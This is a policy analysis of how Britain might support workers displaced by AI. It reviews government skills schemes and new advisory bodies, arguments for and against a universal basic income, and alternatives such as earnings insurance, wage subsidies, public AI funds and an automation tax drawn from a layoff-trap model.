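In April the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones said the programme was welcome but "not enough", citing government research which found that 84 per cent of people in work had done no AI training in the past year. He wanted personal learning accounts, which would let people choose their own training. Lloyd replied that the programme was "extremely ambitious in its reach". This answered his complaint about numbers, but she did not discuss the learning accounts, the part of his question that might help someone change occupation.

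MPs on the Business and Trade Committee were blunter. When Blair McDougall, a business minister, mentioned Skills England, the government's skills agency, Byrne said the agency had just told the committee that what Britain needed "was not in place at the moment". McDougall pointed to a new apprenticeship for AI practitioners. He also calculated that if training made 10 million people 1 per cent more productive, the economy would gain about £7.5 billion. The arithmetic is right, but the 1 per cent is an assumption, and a short online course might have no lasting effect. Dan Aldridge, the Labour MP for Weston-super-Mare, complained that the national schemes didn't allow for what his constituency needed. McDougall cited Barnsley, where the government was testing a "tech town" that brings public and private help together in one place.

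*Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, the Trades Union Congress's evidence to the same committee, did not predict a rapid collapse in employment, and it welcomed several of the government's measures. But the TUC called for a more comprehensive national plan, with union representatives helping to run the skills schemes and employers obliged to spend more on training. In the longer term, it wanted stronger contributory benefits, which people earn through their work record, to support them between jobs. It therefore agreed with supporters of a basic income that people need an income while they train, but it preferred a different type of payment.

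Kendall said in a June speech that workers should have a say in how their employers introduce AI, but she made no promise about benefits. She chose Mike Clancy, who leads the Prospect union, to co-chair the new alliance. In September, Grant still judged that the workforce lacked the skills to make transformative use of AI.

### The Future of Work Unit and the AI Economics Institute

Kendall's other announcement in January was the AI and the Future of Work Unit. The Institute for the Future of Work traces the idea to its Pissarides Review, which had recommended a unit at the centre of government. Kendall based the unit in her department, although it was to work with the Treasury, the Department for Work and Pensions and others. Its expert panel included Clancy and the economists Daniel Susskind and Diane Coyle, according to Bectu's *Government appoints Mike Clancy to new AI and Future of Work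 panel*.

The unit's job was to monitor AI's effects on work. Markson (2026) reported in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* that it would also advise on when new policies should begin. This second task matters here because someone would have to judge when to introduce a payment for displaced workers. But the unit could only advise and coordinate, and its published remit gave it no power to change benefits or pay anyone.

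On 25 February Lord Pitkeathley, a Labour peer, said that ministers did not appear to have tested a scenario in which AI removes jobs much faster than new ones appear, as Hansard's *AI* (2026) records. Lord Leong replied for the government that the unit would provide evidence and that 10 million workers would get new skills, but he did not say that anyone had tested such a scenario.

The chancellor later announced a body that could run it, the AI Economics Institute, in the spring. In June, HM Treasury and DSIT's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) set out its remit. The institute belongs jointly to the two departments and has absorbed the unit. Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. The institute will collect data on how firms use AI and model how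 different rates of progress would affect jobs, productivity and the public finances, which ought to cover Pitkeathley's scenario.

The institute has better access to information than the unit had at its launch. More than 20 large companies have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work, and the institute takes over the unit's arrangement with LinkedIn. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have signed a statement promising to collaborate, but it does not commit them to share any particular data. The institute will publish only "selected analysis", so outsiders may not see all its findings. Its founding document also says that it is "not a policy-setting body", so ministers could ignore its economists if they advised that Britain needed a basic income.

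In July the Labour MP Justin Madders complained that he had seen little from the unit beyond a press release in January, though the government had also published an assessment of the evidence on jobs. Narayan replied that the institute had released its first significant publication in June and was still recruiting. He offered to write to the committee with the number of staff.

According to Traders Union's *UK AI institute chair warns companies are using AI*, Johnson warned that companies are using AI mainly to cut staff, and that younger workers face some of the greatest disruption unless AI also creates new tasks for people.

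### The investment minister's warning

Stockwood, whose job was to bring investment to Britain, warned that AI would make whole industries disappear. British outlets were reporting his warning on 29 January, the day DSIT published its progress report. His brief included the Office for Investment, which was to help the growth zones' delivery unit deal with investors.

This can look like a contradiction. Training is a good main remedy if displaced workers have other jobs to go to, but a basic income is most attractive if many of them don't. A government that took that second possibility seriously would have a reason to slow AI adoption until a basic income was ready, but Kendall wanted to speed it up. Stockwood had also once suggested a windfall levy on technology companies, while his government was now offering some of them cheaper electricity. An investor who knew about both might reasonably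 wonder which policy would last.

Another view is that people will accept AI only if they know that someone will look after them when it goes wrong. Kendall came close to saying this. In January she said Britain would succeed only if people had confidence in AI and the government supported them through the changes. In June she warned that the public would be "far more reluctant to adopt AI" if its promoters ignored fears about jobs. Narayan told MPs that a lasting consensus behind AI depended on spreading its gains across people and places.

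An office worker who expects to lose her salary to software has good reason to resist it at work and to vote for a party that promises to restrict it. If the economy gains more than she loses, the winners can compensate her and still be better off. A credible promise to do so gives her less reason to object. Politicians still worried about such resistance after Starmer left office. International Business Times UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026) reported that Jones, a former Cabinet minister, feared a "populist backlash" if AI removed jobs faster than new ones appeared.

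Seeking AI investment can be reconciled with the warning about job losses, partly because British employers can replace workers with AI that runs in data centres abroad. Turning away a data centre in north Wales would lose Britain the investment without saving the job of a paralegal in Leeds, whose employer could replace her with AI that runs in Virginia. Kendall's adoption target is harder to reconcile with the warning, because it was meant to bring AI into British workplaces sooner.

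But in January 2026 the government was offering displaced workers little beyond short courses and a research unit, so there was little compensation to win people over. Stockwood's "concessionary arrangement" would have filled that gap, whether or not a basic income is the best way to do it.

It would also need funding, and the growth zones may not provide much. Narayan told MPs that 70 to 75 per cent of a data centre's value goes to chip companies, which are mostly abroad, and the AI Economics Institute describes Britain as a net importer of AI services and infrastructure. A windfall levy might recover some of the profits, but it would make Britain less attractive to the investors Stockwood's job was to bring in.

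## The case against a basic income made by think tanks and commentators

Few critics replied to Stockwood directly. Kristian Niemietz answered him in *Universal Basic Income?*, published on 1 February 2026 in a newsletter from the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a free-market think tank in London. A Financial Times column, *UBI fans must remember a job is about more than the money*, mentioned him by name. Ben Guerin discussed his remark in *The surprising truth about AI and jobs*, written for The Spectator that April. The other critics below wrote about UBI, or about AI and work, without mentioning him.

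Niemietz wrote that "Stockwood and his allies" expected AI to cause mass unemployment and thought UBI was the best way to cushion it. He disputed both claims, but Stockwood made neither in his published remarks, so part of the newsletter's criticism applies only to a stronger position than his. Its argument about where new jobs come from also applies to milder forecasts.

The Financial Times columnist summarised Lord Stockwood more carefully, as saying that a UBI may be a necessary tool. The columnist thought AI would probably resemble the railways, which changed society but benefited passengers more than the companies that built them. Guerin, who co-founded a creative and digital agency, hardly discussed UBI. He disputed the premise that AI leads to job losses, citing a European Central Bank study of 5,000 eurozone firms in which companies that adopted AI were 4 per cent more likely to hire.

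### Whether new jobs replace old ones

Niemietz's main argument has four steps:

1. AI lets an industry produce as much as before with fewer workers.
2. If the firms in that industry compete, they pass the saving on to customers in lower prices.
3. Customers then have money left over, which they spend on other things.
4. The businesses that sell those other things take on staff.

Jobs therefore move between industries while their total number stays roughly the same, and everybody ends up richer. If AI lets solicitors cut the fee for a house purchase from £1,000 to £600, the buyer has £400 left and might spend it on a decorator. Niemietz's own example is eating out, which had no category in the official survey of family spending in the 1950s because households spent nearly everything on necessities.

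Economists use the term "lump-of-labour fallacy" for the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine takes over leaves less for people. *AI and the Jobs Apocalypse That Wasn't*, published by the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, gives the standard answer that there is no fixed amount of work because human wants are infinite. It uses radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would take over the field within five years, yet a decade later American radiologists were still in demand and earned over $500,000 on average.

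Both sides of this argument accept that whole occupations can disappear. The Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026), a post on an economics blog, notes that the United States had 350,000 telephone switchboard operators in 1950, before the job disappeared. By the 1900 census, there were too few blacksmiths to count as a separate occupation.

Niemietz's second step depends on competition between AI companies. If a handful of them can charge high prices for their systems, they will keep much of the £400. The fourth step is more doubtful. Unlimited wants guarantee unlimited demand for goods and services, but machines could produce them instead of people. Businesses that grew after earlier inventions had to hire because the new machines couldn't also do the new jobs.

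The Adam Smith Institute, another free-market think tank but one that has long favoured a basic income, gives roughly that answer to the objection. It argues that if AI outperforms people at both physical and mental work, they will have little left to sell for a decent wage. They would still have what economists call a comparative advantage in the work where they fall least far behind the machines, but that work might not pay enough to live on.

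This reply shows that history can't settle the question, but not that the jobs will go. The institute's article assumes that AI has superhuman ability at every human task and that no new jobs replace the lost ones at a liveable income. The second assumption is the point Niemietz disputes, so it can't count as evidence against him.

Guerin uses Adam Smith's pin factory to explain why jobs survive even when AI does many of their tasks. Ten men in the factory could make 48,000 pins a day by dividing up the work. Textbooks use the example to show how a job breaks into tasks, and Guerin adds that each man's output also had to fit the next man's technique, which took trust and practice. He estimates that a machine could now do about 40 per cent of what an organisation in the knowledge economy does, and that the rest is relationships, judgment and taste.

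Guerin gives no source for that split beyond his own experience. His other evidence is better but doesn't prove much about the future. He cites American government projections that employment will grow by 2033 among software developers (18 per cent), financial advisers (17 per cent) and lawyers (5 per cent), all of whom do work that AI can partly do. Those projections could be wrong, and although the European finding is based on observation, firms that are already growing may be more likely both to buy AI and to hire.

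Stockwood could give a simpler answer, based on timing. Niemietz says that prices fall "in due course" and that the pattern is hard to spot in the short term. Meanwhile, a redundant paralegal has to pay her rent, and a decorator's firm may not hire her. Total employment can recover even if she never again earns as much as she did. The state's finances also suffer if old jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. Darren Jones, the former Cabinet minister, warned of falling tax revenue and rising welfare costs at the same time, according to International Business Times UK.

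Stockwood was talking about "jobs that go immediately", so he could accept all four of Niemietz's steps and still want to help people through the gap between jobs. How long that gap lasts is a question of fact, but a temporary gap is a better argument for temporary help than for a permanent income for everyone.

### Paying people who lost nothing

Paying everybody looks like a wasteful way to support people whose jobs AI has removed, because most of the money would go to people who had not lost their jobs. Niemietz objects to a system that would entitle James Dyson and the Duke of Westminster to benefits. He grants that it would need fewer officials, but writes that the government could also save on administration by giving every police force the same budget regardless of local crime, which would make policing worse.

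In *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won't solve the AI jobs apocalypse*, an August 2026 commentary for City AM, Eve Nicholson argues that UBI would cost too much to be politically possible. She puts the cost of paying every adult about £400 a month at more than £200 billion a year.

The Adam Smith Institute replies persuasively that a means-tested benefit is the same as a universal payment combined with a high tax on claimants. Some claimants lose 55p of Universal Credit for each extra pound they earn. A benefit of £400 a month that shrank at that rate from the first pound would run out when monthly earnings reached about £727. The state could produce the same result by paying everyone £400 and taxing the first £727 of their monthly earnings at 55 per cent. Anyone earning £727 or more would pay the whole £400 back in tax.

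Who is better off after tax matters far more than who gets the payment before it. Niemietz's police comparison misses this because the government doesn't tax back a police force's budget. The institute adds that around a quarter of the people entitled to means-tested help never get through the process, whereas Child Benefit reaches nearly all the families it is meant for. Niemietz accepts that targeting requires officials to check people's income, assets and family status, and says he isn't "exactly in love" with that system. He still prefers it, and would simplify Universal Credit.

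This answers the complaint about dukes and billionaires but not the one about scale. To take the money back from people in work, the government would have to raise taxes on millions of workers unaffected by AI. Even those who broke even would keep less of each extra pound they earned, and the institute concedes that broad income tax rises may lead people to work less. The choice then depends on how many redundant workers a targeted scheme would miss. Supporters would need to estimate that number for AI redundancies in particular.

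Nicholson also expects a UBI to push up prices. She argues that AI may make software and administration very cheap, but it can't quickly produce more land, houses or licensed doctors, and people would spend their extra cash on those things. A tax-funded UBI would mostly move spending from some people to others, so overall prices need not rise much. Rents could rise more if the money went to tenants in places with too few homes. But any large cash benefit would have the same effect, so this is as much a reason to build houses as to reject a UBI.

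### Whether unconditional money weakens the reason to work

In March 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, published *UBI*, an attack on basic income. Much of the paper mocks the idea's supporters, but ITIF also argues that a UBI would increase dependency. It says that the longer people are out of the labour market, the longer they tend to stay out, and that a UBI would let them stay out without penalty, so more of them would lose touch with work for good.

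The premise about time out of work is plausible, but people with the poorest prospects stay unemployed longest whatever the benefit system does, so the pattern doesn't show how much of the harm comes from being out of work. A UBI can also encourage work as well as discourage it. If an unemployed woman takes a part-time job at £500 a month and her benefit falls by 55p for each pound she earns, she is £225 better off. Under a UBI she would keep the full £500, less tax. But a guaranteed income also makes it easier for her to turn the job down, and the taxes that pay for a UBI may be high.

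Economic theory can't determine which effect is larger, so the objection depends on what trials have measured. Supporters point to results from abroad, and Mureithi cites an experiment in Stockton, California, and Alaska's annual payment to residents as evidence that unconditional cash does not discourage employment.

In a Substack newsletter, Niemietz agrees that people want to accomplish things and would not sit idle, but he worries that a UBI would cut the link between what they do and what anyone else wants. He predicts that people "would write Substacks on wine" and that many more would become novelists, musicians, actors or full-time political activists, fields he thinks already have too many people.

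For this to happen, the payment would have to be large enough to live on, and £400 a month is not. The recipients would also have to be giving up work that somebody would have paid for. If AI has already removed the demand for a translator's work, the economy loses little when she writes a novel. Niemietz can reply that she would have found other paid work, but that again relies on his argument about new jobs.

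A 2026 article from the free-market foundation ECAEF, also critical of UBI, found little or no evidence that unconditional money boosts creativity, entrepreneurship or volunteering. The article uses this finding against supporters who promise more of all three, but it also casts doubt on his forecast that UBI would flood the arts, since that would require the money to produce more artists.

Supporters also point to unpaid care. A man who leaves a telesales job to look after his mother does valuable work that he isn't paid for, so market demand is a poor test of whether his time is well spent. This is a good reply to Niemietz, though a government could also pay carers directly.

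A moral objection underlies the dispute about incentives, that people who work should not have to support people who could work and choose not to. Evidence from trials won't remove this objection, and voters seem to find it persuasive. Prospect's *Universal Basic Income* (2018) argued that the policy was unpopular and that voters thought the priority should be making work pay. Nicholson notes that over three-quarters of Swiss voters rejected a basic income in a 2016 referendum. Both results predate today's AI, and the Common Sense Policy Group's later experiment found that British respondents preferred fewer conditions on welfare. People may want a gentler benefits system but still expect claimants to give something in return.

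### What a job gives besides wages

The Financial Times columnist thinks that having a job is valuable beyond the pay. Cash can replace the wage, but a job also lets people meet others they otherwise wouldn't, and gives them a routine and perhaps a sense of meaning. The columnist therefore concludes that the state should accept some cost to keep work available, for instance by adapting workplaces for people with mobility problems, subsidising employers who hire beginners, or topping up low pay. In this view, the state's role is to protect everyone's chance of having some job, not to protect any particular person's job from technology.

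The column goes further than most critics would. If forced to choose between extreme limits on AI and paying most people to do nothing, the columnist would choose the limits: "we should switch off the machine and stop talking about UBI, too." The columnist does not expect Britain to face that choice.

The premise has decent support. The Conversation's *Why unemployment* (2026) says that losing work often does as much psychological as financial damage. In *The paradox of work*, Tim Harford (2026) discusses the American Life Histories, a collection of ordinary people's accounts of their lives. The interviewees often mentioned friends and family, but they also repeatedly stressed work as a foundation for a meaningful life. Harford notes that the interviews took place when many people had no work, which may have made the interviewees value it more.

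Some on the left agree. Jon Cruddas and Tom Kibasi, writing from the Labour side in Prospect's *A universal basic mistake* (2016), quoted Franklin Roosevelt's praise of the "joy and moral stimulation of work" and saw UBI as a direct challenge to that view. An article in Social Europe warned that years of living passively on benefits wear away people's skills and morale.

A woman whose employer has replaced her with software has already lost her routine and her colleagues, and she won't get them back whether or not she receives a monthly payment. The value of work therefore counts against UBI only if the payment leads people to leave jobs they would have kept, or leads ministers to stop trying to create new ones. Social Europe's article raises the second concern, objecting that UBI treats large-scale unemployment as something people must "fatalistically" accept, when governments could choose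 otherwise. A government could in principle pay a UBI and still create jobs, though a costly UBI would leave less money for doing so.

Sage, in a post for a London School of Economics blog, replies that societies can change the status they give to paid work. Sage argues that British politics divides people into "strivers and skivers" and that a UBI is one practical way to weaken that habit. A UBI might well reduce the shame of being out of work, but it would not supply a routine, and a change in how the country regards work would come too late for people who lose their jobs in the next few years.

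Guerin thinks a redundant worker usually has the skills but no longer knows whom to ring or whose emails matter. He says anyone starting a new job spends the first six months learning this, and that retraining schemes ignore it. That is a fair criticism of the retraining half of Stockwood's suggestion and of the government's short courses. But it doesn't weaken the case for income support, because if people need months to rebuild their contacts as well as their skills, they need money for longer.

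In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (2025), Joanna Bryson, who teaches AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, argues that a job gives people security because someone depends on them. The payer of a basic income doesn't depend on the people who receive it, and if money runs short, the payer "can just cut off the spigot". Nicholson similarly fears that funding UBI with a tax on AI companies would make citizens passive beneficiaries of a system that technology executives fund.

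Supporters can answer that a tax is a legal duty, so the executives would have no right to stop paying. They can also say that a payment every voter receives is harder to cut than one for a minority. These points answer Nicholson's fear fairly well but Bryson's less well, because people whose labour nobody needs would have only their votes, whereas workers can strike and customers can go elsewhere.

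### Whether to wait for a crisis

ITIF also argues that there is no hurry to introduce a UBI. It noted that American unemployment was 4.3 per cent in January 2026, more than a percentage point below its 50-year average, and that job losses from closures and downsizing in early 2025 were the lowest since records began in 1995. It asked supporters to raise the idea again when unemployment passed 10 per cent outside a recession, and its author offered to bet that this would never happen. On this view, offering people a UBI now only feeds their fear of AI.

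Britain was also well short of that threshold. Unemployment stood at 4.9 per cent in June 2026, according to the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, so the rate would have had to double to reach it. Ruth Curtice (2026), the foundation's chief executive, had described a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in several countries in *Jobs-pocalypse or productivi-splosion?*. More than 80 per cent of firms reported that AI had changed neither employment nor productivity over the past three years. They expected it to cut employment by about 0.7 per cent over the next three, mainly through hiring fewer people. Curtice wrote this three weeks after Stockwood's interview and did not mention him or UBI.

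These figures are a good reason not to start paying a UBI in 2026, but a weaker reason not to prepare for one, because the Adam Smith Institute thinks Britain would need five to ten years to phase it in while abolishing much of the present benefits system. The unemployment rate also gives poor warning of job losses, because it leaves out people who have given up looking for work. Niemietz accepts that AI may differ from earlier technologies and calls this "a good enough reason to do something", but he doesn't think it justifies introducing a UBI.

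ITIF also argues that even total automation might do little harm. If AI did all the work, it says, prices would fall almost to nothing, with cars at $50 and haircuts at 10 cents, and people could live well on 10 or 20 hours of paid work a year. But someone would still have to want to hire them for those hours. Nicholson's point about housing also applies here, because automation would not create more land in London, so a tenant with no wage could still struggle to pay her rent even if she could afford a $50 car.

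## The case for other ways to support workers or share AI's gains

Many people who expect AI to displace workers prefer other remedies to UBI. Some would insure workers' earnings or top up low wages. Others would give staff a say in how employers use AI, give the public a stake in the companies that profit from it, or tax automation to discourage it.

### Insuring earnings

Under earnings-related unemployment insurance, workers and employers pay contributions out of wages, and a worker who loses her job receives a share of her former pay for a limited time. If the share were 60 per cent, a paralegal who had earned £2,500 a month would get £1,500. The payment would not depend on her partner's salary or the reason for her redundancy, so nobody would have to decide whether AI had caused it.

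The insurance payment reflects the rent and bills the paralegal took on while she was earning, which a flat payment to everybody can't do. But insurance does little for people with short work records and the long-term unemployed, the groups that worried Marinescu. If AI has permanently removed the paralegal's occupation, insurance only delays the fall in her income.

Britain already has a contributory benefit for jobseekers, but it pays a flat rate for six months at most. In its evidence to the Business and Trade Committee, the TUC called for stronger contributory benefits in a single line, without proposing a rate or duration.

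The American columnist Matt Bruenig is more confident about the tools that already exist. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026), he argues that the solutions to insecurity "have already been figured out" and that productive technologies make them easier to carry out. His editor notes in the introduction that most Americans have no job at any given time, once children, old people and full-time carers are counted. Rich countries therefore have long experience of supporting people without wages. This is more reassuring about whether a country could afford mass unemployment than about how fast it could respond, because redundancies may rise more quickly and less predictably than the number of pensioners.

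### Topping up low wages

A wage subsidy gives money from general taxation to people in low-paid jobs. The main American one is the earned income tax credit, which Gerald Ford signed into law in 1975. It reduces a low-paid worker's tax bill, and if the credit is larger than the bill, the government pays her the difference.

In a Guardian analysis, *Why Universal Basic Income Still Can't Meet the Challenges*, Porter (2025) wants to improve that credit instead of introducing a UBI. He thinks America's present problem is that many service jobs don't pay a living wage, and that paying everybody is an extremely expensive way to fix it. He also thinks a UBI would be too small if AI did nearly all the work. The $1,000 a month that the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang proposes for every adult would leave a couple with two children 25 per cent short of the poverty line. Giving every adult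 the median American wage, about $53,000 a year, would cost over $14 trillion, about 45 per cent of national output.

In a third case, between Porter's two, AI removes a fair number of jobs and leaves the rest. A wage subsidy would give the redundant paralegal nothing until she found another job. It would then help if the new job paid less than her old one, and Universal Credit already does some of this in Britain. But employers may take part of the subsidy by offering lower wages, knowing the state will top them up.

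Porter suggests redistributing ownership of the robots in a future with little human work. Like Bryson, he doubts people would be secure living on payments that others controlled.

### Bargaining before the jobs go

Insurance and wage subsidies help people whose income has already fallen. The TUC wants workers to have some power earlier, when their employer is deciding which technology to buy and how to use it. It would extend employers' legal duty to bargain with unions to cover the introduction of AI and other new technology. It would also explore sector-wide agreements, require an assessment of AI's impact on each workplace, and give elected workers a third of the board seats in firms with more than 250 employees.

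Staff could use these rights to negotiate retraining, shorter hours, higher pay or a promise of no redundancies in return for accepting a new system. The employer would pay for this out of the system's savings. To help workers whose employers share none of the savings, the TUC also wants the Treasury to tax wealth, tax capital gains at the same rates as income, and increase the surcharge on banks.

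Bargaining mainly helps people who already have a job and someone to represent them. The TUC itself says that displacement is concentrated in junior roles, and a firm can cut those by hiring fewer school leavers and graduates. The people it doesn't hire aren't represented in the bargaining, although a union could bargain for a minimum number of trainees.

### A public stake in AI

In August 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, proposed a National AI Dividend Fund. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) describes it as a permanent public wealth fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure, data or other scarce assets help to create private value. It would expand Sovereign AI, an existing government fund that buys early-stage stakes in companies.

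Companies might agree because they need things the state controls. Ofgem, the energy regulator, said in July that another 315 data-centre projects had applied for grid connections, and Byrne writes that firms such as Microsoft are getting connection dates as late as 2033. A company might well give up some shares to connect five years sooner. Byrne's bargain would require shares in exchange for the kind of help that the growth zones already offer.

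He also thinks Britain needs the fund to win people over to AI. He cites a King's College London poll in which 69 per cent of the public were worried about the economic consequences of AI job losses, and only 7 per cent thought society would share the benefits fairly. Two weeks later, in *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall*, Byrne (2026) added that workers and the public sector would help build the AI economy through research funding, procurement and public datasets. The Labour MP Anna Gelderd had already compared AI with North Sea oil that July. In *Britain must control the value created from our own data*, Gelderd (2026) warned that if Britain did not control that value, somebody else would.

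One weakness of the comparison with oil is that companies had to come to Britain to extract the oil under its waters, whereas they can build AI elsewhere and sell it here. The Institute for the Future of Work's *US politics is busy debating public AI ownership* (2026) calls Britain's position "more hazardous" than America's. Owning a share in a data centre in Cumbria does not give the owner a stake in the Californian company whose models run there.

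A fund could avoid this by buying shares in the AI companies themselves. Lib Dem Voice's *A Liberal answer to artificial intelligence* proposes a Citizens' Ownership Fund that would do so. It would keep the capital invested and pay every citizen an equal dividend, as Alaska does with its oil money. The Institute for Public Policy Research's earlier paper, *Our Common Wealth*, proposed a similar British fund that would pay a universal dividend to young people.

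But the fund would first have to acquire the shares. It would need about £1.4 trillion to pay each of Britain's roughly 69 million people £1,000 a year from a 5 per cent return.

The American senator Bernie Sanders wants the US government to take a 50 per cent share in the leading AI companies and pay citizens a 5 per cent annual dividend. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* values the four leading developers at about $7.7 trillion. If the dividend were 5 per cent of the public stake's value, it would come to about $190 billion a year, or roughly $560 for each American. Britain has no comparable companies in which to take such a stake. A British fund would probably take many years to pay a useful dividend, so it would be a poor remedy for workers who lose their jobs soon.

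Sam Altman has moved in the same direction and now favours "collective ownership" of aspects of AI, according to Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*. OpenAI, which he runs, has proposed a fund that would invest in AI and other companies and pass the returns to citizens. Payouts would therefore rise and fall with the markets, as the technology blog Fanatical Futurist (2026) points out, while a tenant's rent stays the same.

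If AI does as well as Altman expects, a stake could eventually be worth more than any basic income a government would agree to pay. Such a stake would also suit OpenAI, because voters who depended on AI dividends would have a reason to oppose taxes or rules that reduced AI companies' profits.

### Why firms may automate too much

All these remedies except bargaining largely leave the decision to automate to the employer. Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University think the problem starts with that decision. Their 2026 paper, *The AI Layoff Trap*, uses a mathematical model to show how competing firms can lay off so many workers that they hurt their own profits.

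Displaced workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving on her wage but bears only a small part of the fall in her spending, because she also bought from its rivals. Every firm has the same incentive, so they all automate, and together they lose more sales than any of them took into account.

In the paper's example, seven firms each have 100 jobs, and each job costs £100 a day in wages. The values, converted here into pounds, are illustrative and not estimates for any real economy. AI can do a job for £30, which saves £70, but each job is harder to hand over than the last. Integrating AI into the tenth job costs about £10 a day, and into the fiftieth about £50.

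A displaced worker recovers 30 per cent of her old pay of £100 through a new job or benefits, so her income falls by £70. Workers spend half their income on what the seven firms sell, so the firms lose £35 of sales between them, or £5 each.

A firm deciding alone weighs the £70 saving against its £5 in lost sales, so it automates until the integration cost reaches £65, at the 65th job. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full £35 in lost sales and stop at the 35th job.

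| Daily result at each firm | 35 jobs automated | 65 jobs automated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Saving on wages, after paying for AI | £2,450 | £4,550 |
| Integration costs | £612.50 | £2,112.50 |
| Lost sales | £1,225 | £2,275 |
| Profit compared with no automation | +£612.50 | +£162.50 |
| Income of the original 100 workers | £7,550 | £5,450 |

Owners and workers are both worse off when each firm automates 65 jobs, but no firm can avoid this by automating less on its own. If one stopped at 35 while the other six automated 65, it would still lose most of the same sales but without the extra savings, and its profit would be £287.50 lower than before anyone automated.

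In the paper's model, each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs, while the share that maximises the firms' combined profit is (s − ℓ)/k. Here s is the saving per job, N is the number of firms and k measures how steeply integration costs rise. Each displaced worker reduces the firms' combined sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage, η is the share of that wage the worker recovers and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the firms' products. With more firms, each bears less of ℓ, so the gap between the two shares widens. A monopolist would bear all of ℓ and stop at 35.

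### What a basic income and an automation tax would change

Suppose a UBI added £700 a day to spending on the seven firms' products. Each firm would take in an extra £100 a day whether it automated 35 jobs, 65 or none. Replacing the 65th worker would still be profitable, so each firm would still do it. In the model, UBI raises living standards and profits but doesn't change the number of layoffs.

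A tax on profits does no better, because a firm's most profitable choice is the same whether it keeps three-quarters of its profit or all of it. By this reasoning, a tax would slow AI adoption only if it fell on the use of AI, though Marinescu expected a tax on technology companies to slow it. Giving workers shares in their own employers also does little to limit automation. Even if the seven firms gave all their profits to their staff, each would still automate about 61 jobs.

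Unemployment insurance has a subtler effect because it pays only the people who lose their jobs. If it raised the share of pay they recovered from 30 to 60 per cent, the firms would lose £20 of sales per displaced worker instead of £35. The number of automated jobs that is best for the firms as a group would rise to 50, but the firms would automate about 67. The gap between the two numbers would shrink from 30 jobs to 17 because each layoff would reduce sales by less, although two more people at each firm would lose their jobs.

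Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on each automated task closes the gap completely. Economists call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm they do to others. Here the harm to rivals is £30, the £35 of lost sales minus the £5 the firm already bears. With a £30 tax, a firm gains only £35 per job before integration costs, so it stops automating at the 35th job.

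The tax would raise £1,050 a day from each firm, which the government could spend on wage insurance or retraining. The firms would probably object. Each would need about £600 back to be no worse off than before the tax. That would leave about £450 for the workers, before counting what the workers then spent with the firms.

How far this applies to Britain depends on how quickly displaced workers find new jobs, which is where Niemietz disagrees with the pessimists. If those workers recovered all their lost pay, the gap would disappear. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little and the right policy would be a subsidy. The paper describes itself as identifying "a structural vulnerability rather than diagnosing an active crisis".

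The model also leaves out much of Niemietz's mechanism. Its firms don't pass lower costs on to customers, so no house buyer has £400 left over to spend on a decorator. In the basic version, owners spend none of their profits with the firms. If they spent half, each firm would still automate about 61 jobs, so the result would still hold. The paper also argues that adding more industries would make the problem worse, since layoffs in one reduce spending in all the others. But a single-industry model counts money that moves to another industry as lost, even if it creates jobs there.

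A government would also have to work out which tasks a firm had automated, perhaps from payroll and purchasing records. The paper warns that one country acting alone could push AI adoption abroad. Britain could tax a law firm in Leeds for using AI even if the computers were abroad, but the firm might then move the whole job overseas.

Sector-wide bargaining might achieve something similar. The paper rejects voluntary agreements because each firm gains by breaking them and its rivals can't see how much it automates. A legally binding agreement would be different, especially if union members inside each firm could report how much it automates. The TUC's proposal for sectoral bargaining may therefore be more useful than company-by-company deals, though firms in the sector would still face foreign competitors.

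### Santens on the purpose of a basic income

Supporters of UBI can accept that it wouldn't prevent layoffs, since many of them never meant it to. Santens, in *Eduardo Porter is Still Wrong About UBI and AI*, calls it a foundation on which people earn other income. He accuses Porter of attacking a payment that replaces everyone's wages, which campaigners aren't proposing. Santens doesn't mention the layoff model, but his point applies to it too. Like fire insurance, UBI can be worth having even if it doesn't prevent the harm it protects against.

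Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas largely agree. They describe UBI as a complement to the automation tax that could buy time, and say their result doesn't cover every UBI design. But they warn that extra spending could attract new firms into an industry, and that with more competitors, each firm would have less reason to limit its automation.

Santens also objects to wage subsidies because they exclude people who volunteer or care for relatives without pay. And he thinks UBI would strengthen unions, since workers with a guaranteed income could afford to strike for longer. The payment would have to cover most of their bills for that to work.

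He goes further and says that spending from UBI would create jobs, reducing net job losses. The layoff model can't test this because each firm in its basic version always produces the same amount, so extra spending raises prices and profits but never gives a firm a reason to expand. Real firms with more customers might hire people or buy more AI. And a tax-funded UBI would add to spending only if it moved money from people who would have saved it.

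### Sorting the remedies by aim

*What you really mean when you claim to support UBI*, an online essay about American policy, separates two goals that supporters often combine. It argues that people who want a safety net would do better with a negative income tax, which pays those on low incomes through the tax system. People who want to share the wealth from automation probably need global tax reform. Another goal is to prevent job losses, which few of the remedies would do.

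| Aim | Remedy | Who gets what | When | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing displacement | Automation tax | Some workers keep their jobs | Before a layoff | Employers that automate |
| Preventing displacement | Bargaining rights | Staff gain a say and perhaps a share of the savings | Before the employer introduces AI | The employer |
| Insuring against it | Earnings-related insurance | Redundant workers get part of their old pay | For a limited time after the job goes | Workers and employers |
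| Insuring against it | Wage subsidy | Low-paid workers get a top-up | Once they are back in work | Taxpayers |
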